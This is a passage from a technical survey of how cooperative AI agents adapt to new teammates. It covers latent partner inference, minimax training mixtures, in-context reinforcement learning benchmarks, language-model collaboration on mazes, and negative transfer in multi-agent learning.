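A belief about the teammate can also guide an agent that has no stored policies to mix. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), a language model plays a cooperative cooking game in which two players make burritos. A separate program tracks the teammate's likely role and gives the model a summary. The model, which is instructed to avoid duplicating work, then predicts the teammate's next action and chooses its own.

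Nigam proposes adding inference to GPAT as well. The agent would learn successor features that take a description of the teammate, z, as an extra input, so that it could adjust its values when the teammate changed. It would estimate z during play by working out which goals would explain the new teammates' behaviour. If the estimate were accurate, the values would again describe the current team, as the guarantee requires. The agent would have to watch its teammate before it could rely on those values.

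## Inferring the teammate from the history of play

Nigam's proposal for GPAT would feed a description of the teammate, z, into the stored action values. An agent can also feed z into a policy. It then needs no library, because a single network can play with every teammate and change its choices as z changes. Usually z is a short list of numbers, which researchers call a *latent* representation because no designer decides what each number stands for. In the beam example, one number might track how often the partner pushes. A partner that pushes six times in ten would then fall between the two partners the robot knows, and the robot could respond to that rate instead of treating the partner as one of those two.

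*Online Ad Hoc Teamwork Under Partial Observability* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early method of this kind, ODITS (Online aDaptation via Inferred Teamwork Situations). It is meant for an agent with only a partial view, so it trains two encoders, networks that compress information into a few numbers. The first encoder compresses the full state and the teammates' actions, which a simulator can supply during training, into a description c. The second uses only the agent's recent observations, actions and rewards to produce z, an estimate of c.

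To be useful, c has to help predict the team's long-run reward:

Q(s, a, b) ≈ G(u(a; z), c)

Here u is the agent's estimate of how useful its action a is, and G is a network whose output never decreases as u increases. The action with the highest u is therefore also the best for the team, so the agent doesn't need G or the first encoder after training. A second training term keeps z consistent with c. During play, z sets the weights in the final layers of the network that calculates u, so the agent can change how it plays from one step to the next. Gu and colleagues trained the agent with a small set of teammates and report that it cooperated better with new teammates than agents that choose among types did.

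### Latent strategies learned from recorded games

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes a later method, TALENTS, that keeps a latent representation but divides it into groups. It starts with a population of 24 trained agents and recordings of 500 to 700 games between them, each 2,400 steps long.

An encoder receives 50 steps of one player's observations and actions and gives a probability distribution for z, which has eight numbers. A second network, the decoder, then has to predict the player's next 50 actions from z and the current observation. Training maximises

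average log P(next actions | z, observation) − β · KL(distribution of z, reference distribution)

The first term rewards a z that captures what the player is about to do. The second term uses KL, which measures how much two distributions differ, to keep the encodings from scattering. This makes points between two known players more likely to represent plausible behaviour.

The designers next group the encodings into clusters, each representing one broad strategy. They choose the number of clusters that best separates the groups, which was 11 in one kitchen. To create a partner for each training game, the program picks a cluster and draws a z near its centre, and the decoder generates the partner's actions from that z. The cooperating agent trains with these partners and is given the cluster each one came from. For each cluster, it learns a fixed bonus or penalty for each action, which it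 adds to the scores from its policy network. It might learn to leave the plates to one kind of partner, but it can't learn to do so only when the pot is full, because the adjustment is the same in every situation.

During play, the agent has to infer the cluster. After each of its partner's actions, it updates a weight w for each of the K clusters in two steps:

w′(c) ∝ w(c) · exp(−η · loss(c)), where loss(c) = −log P(action | cluster c)

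new w(c) = (1 − α) · w′(c) + α / K

With η at 1 and α at 0, this would be Bayes' rule. The designers set η at 0.2, which softens each update, and α at 0.4, which divides 40% of the total weight equally among the clusters at every step. A cluster with a low weight can therefore recover within a few steps if the partner changes strategy. However, this also makes the agent rely mostly on its partner's recent play. While the weights are close to equal, evidence from five steps ago counts only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, as much as the latest evidence.

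This rule, known as *fixed share*, has a regret bound. The designers take the bound to mean that, with a new partner, the agent does no worse than the best response to the closest strategy it has seen. But the losses in the rule measure how well each cluster predicts the partner's actions, so the bound applies to predictions and not to the team's score. The fork in the corridor showed how much the two can differ.

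### Tests with programs and with people

The designers tested TALENTS in a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes, three cooking stations and a bonus for fast deliveries. The partners were 12 unseen agents that had each learned to favour or avoid certain jobs, such as washing plates. The designers compared TALENTS with two other methods: GAMMA, which also trains with generated partners but does not infer their strategy, and a method that trains only with the original population. The table gives the average scores when the agents in the training population also had job preferences.

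| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Original population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

In the last kitchen, where each player can do only part of the work, training with the original population gave the best result. The designers suggest that generated partners are often incompetent, so an agent that depends on them for every dish rarely earns a reward to learn from.

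A further test varied the number of clusters. The agent scored 651 with one cluster, which leaves nothing to infer, and 866 with the 11 that the grouping method had recommended. The scores did not rise steadily in between (four clusters gave 620), so some of the difference may be due to luck in training, but this is the most direct evidence that inference itself helps. In another test, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through the game. A version without the sharing step failed to update its belief and scored less in the second half.

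In an online study, 119 people each played three four-minute games, one with each kind of agent. The agents were slowed to match human speed. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly more than teams with either rival, although none of its training data came from people. Players also rated TALENTS higher for fluency and trust than the agent that had trained with the original population.

### What the training population still decides

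An agent that uses a latent representation doesn't need a list of types, but it still depends on past partners. The encoder learns to distinguish only the kinds of behaviour in its recordings, and the policy learns to respond only to those. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* acknowledges that its agent truly generalises only to partners that behave much like those in the training data. Latents can reduce the coverage loss for a teammate whose behaviour falls between that of past partners, but there is no reason to expect the agent to respond well to a teammate outside that range.

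The results with different training populations fit this. TALENTS did best in all four kitchens when it trained with the same kind of partners it was tested with. In the ring kitchen, it scored 648 with that population, compared with 596 and 568 with two others whose members differed mainly because of random starting weights, skill level or a reward for varied actions. In the hallway, the three scores were almost equal, so a mismatched population did not always lower the score by much.

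The designer also decides how often the agent trains with each partner. The usual choice is to draw them equally often. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, instead let an imaginary opponent choose the mixture that is worst for the agent:

max over policies π of [min over mixtures β of Σ β(i) · V(π, i)]

where V(π, i) is the average score of policy π with partner i. The solution has the highest possible worst-case score over the training partners. A second version minimises the largest *regret*, which is the gap between the agent's score with a partner and the best possible score with that partner.

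The two versions lead to different policies in the beam example if the robot cannot watch its partner first. A robot that trains equally with both partners always pushes, because pushing averages 5.5 points (9 with the helpful partner and 2 with the unhelpful one) and clearing rubble earns 5. The worst-case version always clears rubble, like the safe policy described earlier. The regret version pushes with probability 4/7, and with either partner it averages 12/7 points (about 1.7) less than the best response to that partner.

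Villin and colleagues train the policy and the mixture of partners together, giving more weight to partners the agent does badly with. They compared the results in a partially observable cooking game where each soup earns 20 points. Ten agents served as training partners, and ten more from a separate training run served as unseen partners.

| Training mixture | Training partners: average | Training partners: worst | Unseen partners: average | Unseen partners: worst |
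|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case score | 266.9 | 225.3 | 195.7 | 66.0 |
| Worst-case regret | 232.0 | 144.3 | 172.2 | 65.1 |
| Equal shares | 209.7 | 96.8 | 151.4 | 33.6 |
| Copies of itself | 124.8 | 15.7 | 117.4 | 6.7 |

The worst-case mixture almost doubled the worst score with unseen partners compared to equal shares. Caution alone can't explain its advantage, because it also beat equal shares by 57 points on the average over the training partners. Training with equal shares aims to maximize that average, so a fully trained agent could not have been beaten on it, and the equal-shares agent had evidently not finished learning. The shifting mixture probably also helped as a curriculum, by giving the agent more practice where it was weak. In a three-round prisoner's dilemma, where Villin and colleagues could calculate everything exactly, equal shares did give the highest training average,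 8.54 against 7.69.

The guarantee covers only the training partners. With unseen partners, the worst score fell from 225.3 to 66.0. Villin and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for when every real partner is close to a training partner, but the possible loss grows with the square of the game's length, much as in the earlier bound for similar teammates. Even in the three-round game, the bound allowed a loss of 11.25 points when the worst-case score was only 3, although in practice that score did not fall.

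An agent that prepares for the worst case can also fail to learn how to play with good partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst-case mixture consisted of an opponent that always defects, so the agent never learned what to do with one that cooperates.

### Estimating what a partner can do

Latents also tie the description of a partner to one task. If the rescue robot moves from clearing rubble to carrying stretchers, a latent that describes how its partner handles rubble may be useless. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the partner by its *capabilities*, as a list of yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether it can pick things up in the kitchen. This description carries over between tasks, because a partner that cannot lift in one task cannot lift in the next.

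The CE-CM method needs no training population. After each task, the agent draws 500 possible lists of capabilities. For each list, it plans how the two partners would have done the task if the list were correct, and keeps the list if the plan is close enough to what happened. The agent's belief in a capability is the share of kept lists that include it, and it uses these beliefs to plan the next task. The method instead requires a designer who can name the relevant capabilities in advance, and a model of each task for planning.

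In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the robot's estimates of its partner's capabilities were almost perfect after five tasks. The share of the robot's actions that its partner had to correct fell from about 75% to below 30% with a fairly able partner, and to below 5% with a much less able one. The costs assigned to the actions largely determined who should do what, so a robot that knew its partner's limits could predict the plan.

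In Overcooked, the agent learned much about what its partner could not do and gave it fewer impossible jobs, including in combinations of kitchen and recipe it had not seen. But with two of three kinds of partner, the share of corrected actions hardly changed. Several divisions of labour worked equally well, and the agent could not tell from a partner's capabilities which one the partner would follow. In the terms of Shih and colleagues, capabilities belong with the rules of the task, and the agent still has to learn its partner's conventions.

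People are harder to fit because they seldom follow the plan that a program calculates to be best. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 225 games by 15 people whose capabilities the game restricted. When the agent compared each game with a single plan, it got 46% to 75% of the capabilities wrong. Comparing each game with up to 50 plans reduced the errors to 29%, 39% and 27% for the three kinds of restriction. Under the first and third restrictions, players lacked three of the ten capabilities, so an agent that assumed they could do everything would have got 30% wrong, only slightly more than with the 50 plans. Because the analysis used recorded games, it does not show whether the estimates would have helped anyone cook.

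### Learning from context, without changing weights

Each of these methods builds in an assumption about what to infer. A more general approach is to train a large network on the whole history of play so that it learns which parts matter. The network is usually a *transformer*, the kind used in language models, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. *In-context reinforcement learning* trains a transformer on records of play so that it can adapt to a new task by processing its recent experience there, without changing its weights. This has worked in many single-agent tasks. If a fixed teammate is part of the environment, the same method should also work for adapting to new teammates.

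*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* tests this with ICRL4AHT, a benchmark based on OvercookedV2. Each player sees a five-by-five window around itself. A correct dish earns 20 points, a wrong one loses 20, and the recipe changes after each correct delivery.

The researchers compared two main methods. *Algorithm Distillation* (AD) trains a transformer on learning histories, which follow an agent from its first random moves to skilled play. The transformer predicts the agent's next action, and to predict well, it should have to continue the improvement in the history. The *Decision-Pretrained Transformer* (DPT) learns to predict what an expert would do, given some earlier experience with the same partner.

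For each kitchen, the training data came from 80 teammates that had learned by reinforcement learning, some of them trained for best-response diversity. A new agent learned from scratch with each teammate. The test teammates followed four families of hand-written rules. The first family did little without help, the second kept to its own part of the kitchen, the third specialised in one stage of the work, and the fourth did whatever seemed most useful at the moment. In the same situations, learned and hand-written teammates typically made different choices more than half the time. Each method played 100 episodes with each of five teammates per family. The table shows the average scores. The bottom two kitchens were also new to the agent.

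| Kitchen | AD | DPT | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coord simple | 12.5 | 12.5 | 7.7 |
| Coord ring | 13.0 | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| Test simple | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.4 |
| Demo simple | 13.0 | 13.0 | 12.4 |
| Demo wide | 5.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| Test wide | −7.9 | −15.9 | 0.0 |
| Asymmetric (new) | 4.4 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Cramped (new) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.3 |

The researchers conclude that the methods frequently did worse than random play, but the scores show this mainly when both the teammates and the kitchen were new. With new teammates in familiar kitchens, AD averaged 8.1 and DPT 7.4, against 7.4 for random play, and the trained agents did worse in only one kitchen of six. In new kitchens, AD averaged 2.6 and DPT 6.9, against 8.0 for random play.

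Tying with random play is a poor result, and the detailed scores suggest that the trained agents did little more than stay out of their teammate's way. In the first four kitchens, AD and DPT earned exactly 0 with the two least capable families and exactly 40 with the most capable one, where random play earned between 35 and 40. The most capable teammates were evidently delivering the dishes by themselves. Random play probably lost a few points by pressing a button that reveals the recipe but deducts 5 points.

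The two wide kitchens are more informative, because almost no teammate earned anything there with a random partner. In one, the trained agents clearly helped. DPT averaged 14.8 with the family that specialised in one stage, which earned nothing with a random partner. In the other, the trained agents did harm. With the least capable family, AD averaged −18.0 and DPT −23.4, most likely because they kept serving the wrong dish.

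No method improved much with experience either, as measured by the change in average score from the first 20 episodes to the last 20. There may have been little room for improvement in the kitchens where the teammate did all the work, but there was plenty in the wide kitchens.

Including the teammate's actions in the history gave the agents evidence about their teammates, but it didn't help much either. In the kitchen where the agents did harm, AD rose from −7.9 to −3.6 and DPT from −15.9 to −11.8, both still below random play. Across all the familiar kitchens, AD rose from 8.1 to 9.0, but across the new ones it fell from 2.6 to −0.5.

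### Methods, data or too great a shift

A severe shift from learned to hand-written teammates may explain some of the low scores, but it doesn't explain the lack of adaptation. The researchers also tested AD and DPT with learned teammates held out of training. The scores were moderately better, but the agents still hardly improved from one episode to the next.

The hand-written teammates differed from the training teammates in skill as well as style. The researchers had selected training teammates that scored at least 20 points, whereas some of the hand-written ones blocked narrow passages, picked things up without using them, or mostly stood still. An agent that had worked only with competent partners had no examples of how to make up for a bad one.

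Scores stayed almost flat over the episodes even with larger networks, longer histories or a network with recurrent memory. An agent that learned to maximise reward instead of imitating actions also had almost flat scores, averaging 8.3 with new teammates and 3.4 in new kitchens. The researchers conclude that current sequence models struggle to infer a partner's policy. But all these agents learned from the same data, so the experiments cannot show whether the problem lies in the models or the data.

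The data may be flawed. Each learning agent played 1,024 games in parallel and learned from all of them, but each recorded history follows only one of those games, for 146 episodes. A history therefore shows an agent improving but leaves out more than 99.9% of the experience that caused the improvement. A transformer trained on these records could learn that play improves with time without learning how to draw conclusions from a partner's behaviour.

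The agents in these histories were also learning to cook, starting from random moves, so most of their improvement may have had nothing to do with the particular teammate. The standard setting gave the transformer only 500 steps of history at once, or five of the 146 recorded episodes, and a learner may not visibly improve over five episodes. Extending this to 10,000 steps helped somewhat in moderately difficult kitchens but not in the hardest ones, so short histories are at most part of the problem.

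A fairer test of adaptation would use records of an agent that can already cook and meets a series of partners who each need a different response. It would also compare each score with that of the best response to the same teammate, as *JaxAHT* does. TALENTS shows that an agent can adapt within a game when it is designed to make explicit guesses about its partner and revise them by a set rule. However, its partners were more like those it had trained with, so the two results are not directly comparable.

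### Language models with unfamiliar partners

Language models could in principle do without a population of past teammates. Their training text describes people cooperating in many situations, and they can ask a new teammate what it intends to do. *The Collaboration Gap* examined how well 32 models use these advantages.

The task was to find a path through a maze on a six-by-six grid, with a shortest route of seven to nine steps on average. Two models each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed everything. They had to agree on every move, in whatever words or notation they liked, within 50 turns. A third model extracted the agreed route from the conversation. The main score was

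(shortest path from start to goal − distance still to go) / shortest path from start to goal

so a pair that stopped two steps short on an eight-step path scored 0.75. Each model also solved mazes alone, once with a complete map and once with both partial maps. This second test separates the difficulty of combining two maps from the difficulty of working with someone else.

About half of the 32 models were nearly perfect when working alone with a complete map. Splitting the information between two maps significantly lowered the scores of about a third of them. When each model worked with a copy of itself, over 100 games, almost all did significantly worse than they had alone. Small models derived from larger ones had the largest drops. For example, GPT-5-nano's score fell much more than GPT-5's.

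Many failures began because the partners had not agreed on a convention. Two copies of Grok-3 exchanged coordinates, but one gave the row first and the other took the first number to be the column. Neither noticed, because the start (1, 1) and the goal (5, 5) read the same in either order. Stronger models tended to prevent this. OpenAI's o3 began by specifying its coordinate system, stating where the path started and asking for the squares it could not see, while the weaker GPT-4.1-mini explained little more than its symbols. Across a large sample of conversations, pairs that established such common ground scored significantly higher, even after the researchers controlled for model family and path length.

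These models therefore have usable knowledge of the task and, unlike the rescue robot, a way to settle conventions, but they don't reliably use them. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the main result, since a model's most familiar possible partner is a copy of itself. The study also paired different models, with at least 50 games per pair, and found that the score depended heavily on which model spoke first. When a stronger model played the opening turns and a weaker one then took over, the pair recovered much of the lost score. The first few messages establish the notation, and even a weak model can follow it once it is clear.

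Each game began afresh, so the study did not test whether a model learns a partner's habits over repeated games, which the in-context agents failed to do in the kitchen. The models it tested also date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models are considerably more capable, and stronger models tended to cooperate better in the study, so the gap may have narrowed. But Grok-3 and Kimi K2 did worse than the smaller Grok-3-mini, so general ability does not reliably predict how well a model will work with a partner.

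## When transfer helps and when it misleads

Transfer can leave an agent worse off than it would have been without the old knowledge. This is called *negative transfer*, and it seems to have occurred with TrBagg in the pursuit task. Whether an agent is worse or better off depends on the measure used and on what the agent is compared with.

### Four measures of transfer

The usual measures are the *starting score*, the *time to a threshold* (a set score) and the *final score*. A fourth measure adds up all the points the agent loses along the way. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* calls this total *adaptation regret*. Over T games it is

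regret = T · C* − Σ Cₜ

where C* is the highest possible score with that teammate and Cₜ is the agent's expected score in game t.

Suppose a rescue robot gets a new partner, and the best response to that partner earns 9 points an hour. If the robot starts from a policy copied from a past partner, it earns 6 points an hour at first, improves steadily to 7 over 20 hours, and then stays there. If it learns from scratch, it improves steadily from 0 to 9 over 60 hours.

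| Measure | Copied policy | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 6 | 0 |
| Hours to reach 5 points | 0 | 33 |
| Hours to reach 8 points | Never | 53 |
| Final score | 7 | 9 |
| Points lost in the first 100 hours | 210 | 270 |
| Points lost in the first 200 hours | 410 | 270 |

Transfer gives a better starting score but a worse final score than learning from scratch. Either method can do better on the other two measures, depending on where the researchers set the threshold and when they stop counting. The total losses are equal after 130 hours, so copying the old policy is better for partnerships shorter than that, and learning from scratch is better for longer ones.

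Some studies set the threshold at a share of the final score, such as 80%. If they use each agent's final score, an agent that stops improving early gets a lower threshold. The robot with the copied policy needs 5.6 points, which it exceeds from the start, while the robot that learns from scratch needs 7.2 points and takes 48 hours. This measure makes the robot with the copied policy look far quicker, even though it ends up worse.

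Castagna (2025), in *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes how a trained agent's advice on which actions to take can hold a learner back. The advice helps at first, but once the learner has improved, it may override the learner's better choices and keep it from trying other actions. A network copied from a past teammate can have a similar effect, as it did at the fork in the corridor.

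### What each comparison shows

Suppose a robot copies its policy for the most similar past partner, trains it further with the new partner, and then earns 7 points an hour. Learning from scratch for the same amount of time would have earned it 2 points an hour, and using the copied policy unchanged would have earned it 6. Copying the policy for a randomly chosen past partner and training that further would also have earned it 7.

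The robot's 5-point lead over learning from scratch shows that its old knowledge helped. But the unmodified library accounts for 4 of those points, so further training added only 1. Choosing the most similar partner added nothing, since a random one worked just as well. The robot probably benefited from what it knew about rubble and beams, which it could have learned with any partner.

The table applies these three comparisons to the main methods.

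| Method | Better than learning from scratch? | Better than the unmodified library? | Better than a random source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoStageTransfer | Yes | Yes, when added to the library | Not tested, but better than pooling all sources |
| OTLPP | Yes, at the start | With three teammates out of four | Not tested |
| Deep BPR+ | Yes, it learned faster | Unclear | Partly, as some single sources misled the agent |
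| Task and partner modules | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Macop | No clear difference | For about a third of its training teammates | Yes, when choosing a head |
| GPAT | Does not apply, as it learns nothing during play | In four tests out of five | Does not apply, as it uses the whole library |

Only Deep BPR+ and Macop provide evidence that the choice of source matters, and Macop chooses among policies without training them further. Researchers have therefore hardly tested the idea that the past teammate most like the new one is the best starting point for learning.

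The comparisons also differ in difficulty. Nigam and colleagues compared GPAT with the single library policy that turned out to perform best, which is harder to beat than a policy the agent has to choose for itself.

Unequal tuning can also determine which method scores best. *JaxAHT* tried up to 140 combinations of settings for each algorithm on each task, and scores varied widely across combinations. FCP, an older method, trains an agent with independently trained partners saved at several stages of learning. After tuning, it was surprisingly competitive with methods designed to improve on it. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons may have controlled less carefully for computing effort.

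### How researchers produce new teammates

We learn little about cooperating with new teammates from these comparisons if the "new" teammate requires a response the agent already knows. The easiest way to create a new teammate is to leave one out of a pool and train the agent with the rest, as in the soccer test of OTLPP and the main pursuit experiments. Researchers can also use teammates built by other developers, teammates trained with another algorithm, or people.

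Leaving one teammate out of a pool may understate how new a real stranger would be, because teammates in a pool often share an origin. *JaxAHT* tested how well responses transfer by pairing every test teammate with the best responses trained for all the others. Most responses did best with the teammate they were trained for, but some also scored well with others, especially teammates of the same kind.

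Suppose a pool contains eight teammates, four produced by each of two algorithms, and the best response to each teammate earns 1 point with that teammate. That response earns 0.8 with other teammates from the same algorithm and 0.3 with those from the other algorithm. If researchers leave out one teammate, the best remaining response earns 0.8 with it, so the coverage loss is 0.2. If they leave out all four from one algorithm, the loss is 0.7. The second test is closer to meeting a robot from an unfamiliar manufacturer.

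*JaxAHT* provides a more varied set of test teammates for foraging, Overcooked and Hanabi. Some follow hand-written rules. In foraging, for example, they collect objects in a fixed order, head for whatever is convenient, or wait for their partner. Others come from four training algorithms. For Overcooked, the researchers trained policies to imitate the human players in games that Carroll and colleagues had recorded. For foraging, they recorded 1,299 new games played by 180 people and used them to train a capable partner with a human-like style.

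The researchers also checked that the teammates behave differently. Two almost identical teammates may appear to need different responses only because each trained response fails when its partner changes even slightly. To check for this, the researchers trained a network to recognise each pair of teammate and best response from their play. In the Overcooked kitchen they examined, the network's internal representations of different pairs hardly overlapped.

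Even with this set, a test teammate may resemble the training partners. The CoMeDi algorithm supplied both the training partners for some of the benchmark's agents and some of the test teammates. Another algorithm, COLE, did best with test teammates trained by IPPO, in which each agent learns its own policy and treats the others as part of the environment. The researchers take this as a sign that COLE's training partners resembled IPPO agents. Averaging scores over all the test teammates would hide this, so it helps to report scores separately for each kind.

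Teammates can also differ without needing different responses. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) compared plain IPPO with a more complex scheme that rotates varied partners during training. In the one domain tested, IPPO did about as well with new teammates. Plain training may have produced a robust agent, or the new teammates may have required nothing unusual. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by training a best response to each teammate and checking how well it works with the others.

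People may differ from the training partners in more ways than any program does, and policies learned from recorded human games reproduce only some of people's habits.

### Agents trained for strangers in Hanabi

*Towards Few-shot Coordination* tested whether agents trained to play well with strangers also adapt to them quickly. *Off-Belief Learning* (OBL) is one of the best algorithms for playing Hanabi with strangers. An OBL agent learns to interpret earlier moves as if a fixed random policy had made them, so it doesn't rely on private conventions. The study compared OBL with simpler agents trained by playing with copies of themselves. One of these used *independent Q-learning* (IQL), which learns action values and treats the partner as part of the environment.

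The researchers assembled three groups of five partners. Each partner had to play well with at least some other agent, because adapting to a hopeless partner proves little. They measured the diversity of each group as

D = 1 − (average score between different partners) / 25

where 25 is the highest possible score in Hanabi. If the partners average 5 points with one another, D is 0.8. The partners' policies stayed fixed while the agents trained with them.

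All of the agents needed millions of games to adapt to a partner with a different algorithm or network design. At one game a minute, a million games would take almost two years.

With the most diverse group, OBL and IQL started at the same level. IQL was ahead after 20,000 games, but OBL had overtaken it by 200,000. With the other two groups, OBL started much lower and was still behind after 20,000 games. Its average score across partners eventually became the highest. OBL's training to play with strangers therefore gave it little advantage at the start, when an ad hoc agent would need it most.

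The researchers also tested agents trained with *other-play*, which discourages arbitrary conventions by making the agent treat equivalent situations alike, such as those that differ only in the colours of the cards. These agents did worse during adaptation than agents trained with the same algorithms without other-play. Training that helps an agent play with others trained in the same way may therefore not help it adapt to other partners.

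In the comparison between OBL and IQL, the partners included an OBL agent, which probably raised OBL's final score. But every agent adapted using IQL's learning rule, whatever algorithm it had used before, and this may have favoured IQL early on. The study had no agent that learned from scratch, so it does not show how much any of the earlier training helped.

Adaptation regret can mislead here too, because a very low starting score adds so much to the total that it can hide rapid improvement, while a high starting score can hide the lack of it. The researchers therefore also reported scores at several points during adaptation. Changing the training settings, such as having the agent update its policy more often per game, made a substantial difference. But even carefully tuned agents needed at least thousands of games.

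The study called on researchers to work on adapting to partners from a few games as well as on playing with strangers. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) addressed the first of these by giving agents a small sample of data before they play. It then tests them in Hanabi with fixed-behaviour stand-ins for human players. According to *JaxAHT*, these stand-ins learned from about 100,000 human games, and researchers can access them only through an evaluation service. This prevents developers from training agents with the test partners.

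In the new challenge, agents adapt before the game, much as TwoStageTransfer's agent watched its team before joining. The challenge's designers still consider play with unfamiliar partners, especially people, an unsolved problem. By contrast, agents playing with copies of themselves average 24.61 points out of 25 with the best methods.

### Controlled tests of negative transfer

To find out when transfer becomes harmful, researchers need to control how far the source is from the target. *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) does this for a single agent that has data from several source environments but none from the target. The environments share the same states, actions and rewards, and differ only in their dynamics. The agent also knows an upper limit on the total variation distance between the target and each source.

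For each source, the agent considers every environment within that distance and calculates the lowest score a policy could earn in any of them. The target is one of these environments, so the policy must earn at least that much there. Zhang and colleagues tested two ways to combine these guarantees: averaging them over the sources or taking the highest for each action.

The beam example shows the same difference if we treat the partner as part of the robot's environment. Suppose the robot knows that its new partner's chance of pushing is within 0.3 of the helpful partner's 0.9, and within 0.5 of the unhelpful partner's 0.2. The new partner must then push at least 60% of the time, so comparison with the helpful partner guarantees 6 points for pushing. Comparison with the unhelpful partner guarantees 0, because that comparison alone allows for a new partner who never pushes. The average is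 3 points, less than the 5 for clearing rubble, so a robot that averages the guarantees would clear rubble. A robot that uses the highest guarantee would correctly push.

Taking the highest value is safe in this case because every guarantee, including the highest, is a lower limit on the true score. GPAT also takes the highest value, but it chooses among values learned with past teammates, which may be too high for the new one.

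Zhang and colleagues prove that the agent's loss can't exceed the largest gap between a policy's true score and its guarantee. In symbols, if f(π) is the guarantee for policy π, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest guarantee, then

V*(target) − V(chosen, target) ≤ max over π of [V(π, target) − f(π)]

The chosen policy has the highest guaranteed score, so it earns at least as much as the best policy's guarantee. Its true score therefore falls short of the best policy's by no more than the largest gap between a policy's guarantee and its true score. Raising the guarantees tightens this bound, as long as they stay below the true scores.

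Zhang and colleagues tested both methods in FrozenLake, a small game in which the agent crosses slippery ice. The three sources were at distances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.3 from the target. Over ten training runs, the agent did better when it took the highest guarantee than when it averaged, which they attribute to its use of the most informative source. The result supports choosing among sources instead of pooling them, but it does not show the distance at which a source becomes harmful. To find that distance, the researchers would have to move the farthest source closer in steps and also run the test without it.

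In another test, all seven sources were misleading. A robot could search for empty cans, with a large penalty for failure, or wait for someone to bring one. Searching succeeded 85% to 90% of the time in the sources but 10% in the target. Agents that trusted the sources fully kept searching, while the cautious agents waited and scored almost three times as much.

However, the researchers had set the allowed distance at 0.8, just enough to cover the gap between 90% and 10%. An agent that assumed a smaller distance would lose its guarantee, while assuming too large a distance would make it ignore useful knowledge. At the maximum distance of 1, for example, the beam robot would learn nothing from either past partner and would always clear rubble. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with inaccurate distance information may be so cautious that simple averaging does better.

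*ASALT* (Akula, Perepu and colleagues, 2026) transfers knowledge between team tasks by freezing the networks from the old task and training a new network alongside them. Small *adapter* networks translate what an agent sees in the new task into a form the old networks can use. The outputs of the old networks' layers feed into the new network, which learns how much weight to give them. The new network also receives the untranslated observations, so it doesn't have to rely on the old knowledge.

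The researchers chose some pairs of StarCraft battles that call for conflicting tactics, to provoke negative transfer. The table shows results for one such pair, averaged over ten training runs.

| Method | Steps to 80% of final reward (millions) | Final win rate |
|---|---|---|
| ASALT | 2.89 | 0.89 |
| Learning from scratch | 8.87 | 0.89 |
| DANN | 7.87 | 0.77 |
| CycleGAN | 9.21 | 0.76 |
| CORAL | 9.24 | 0.75 |
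| LA-QTransformer | 11.81 | 0.71 |

LA-QTransformer, an earlier transfer method for teams, did worse than learning from scratch on both measures, a clear case of negative transfer. DANN, which the researchers adapted from single-agent learning, reached the threshold sooner than learning from scratch but ended with a lower win rate. If the threshold was 80% of DANN's own final reward, DANN may have reached it sooner because its target was lower.

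The evidence from another pair is weaker because the paper reports two sets of results that differ. In one, LA-QTransformer learned more slowly than an agent starting from scratch and won 46% of its battles, while that agent won 68%. In the other, LA-QTransformer learned faster but won 62%, while the agent starting from scratch won 66%.

When the team shrank from eight units to three, ASALT reached the threshold in about a tenth of the steps that learning from scratch took, but its final win rate was 0.94, compared with 0.96 for learning from scratch. That difference is slightly less than two standard errors, so it may be due to chance.

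Counting steps can also exaggerate the practical benefit. When the team grew from three units to eight, ASALT reached the threshold in about a ninth of the steps needed from scratch, but full training took 27 hours, compared with 49 from scratch. The 27 hours presumably exclude the time spent on the old task.

Neither study varies only the partner. The agent has no partner in the work by Zhang and colleagues, while in the work by Akula and colleagues the battle changes and the whole team trains together. The results therefore don't show how different a teammate can be before transfer becomes harmful.

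Researchers already have the tools for such a test. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* describes cooks controlled by hand-written programs with adjustable settings, such as how often they pick the wrong ingredient or how strictly they keep to their own part of the kitchen. An experimenter could train an agent with cooks at one setting, change the cooks' setting in small steps, and compare transfer with learning from scratch at each step.

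### Where transfer misled, and what helped

Several of the failures happened when the agent gave distant sources too much weight. TrBagg sampled from a pool of examples that came mostly from past teammates, and in FrozenLake, averaging gave the distant source as much influence as the close ones. Judging each source separately helped in both settings. To do this, TwoStageTransfer needs some observations of the new team, and the method of Zhang and colleagues needs a reliable limit on the distance between source and target.

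An agent's old estimates of a situation's value can mislead it even when its old skills are still useful. When the StarCraft team grew from three units to eight, ASALT performed slightly better in the end if it transferred only the networks that choose actions. Also transferring the networks that estimate values made learning faster at first, but Akula and colleagues suggest that values learned for a small team were of limited use in a larger one. GPAT has a similar problem with values that assume a past teammate's help, and difference rewards did not reliably solve it.

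Learning to model teammates can also interfere with learning to play. *JaxAHT* compared a plain agent with two others, LIAM and MeLIBA, that also learn to model their teammates. MeLIBA did much better than the plain agent in Overcooked, where partners take on different roles, but both modelling agents did much worse in a small version of Hanabi. The researchers suggest that the plain agent's memory was already enough to track its partner in Hanabi, so the extra training goal only competed with the reward. Running a plain agent for comparison is a simple way to detect this interference.

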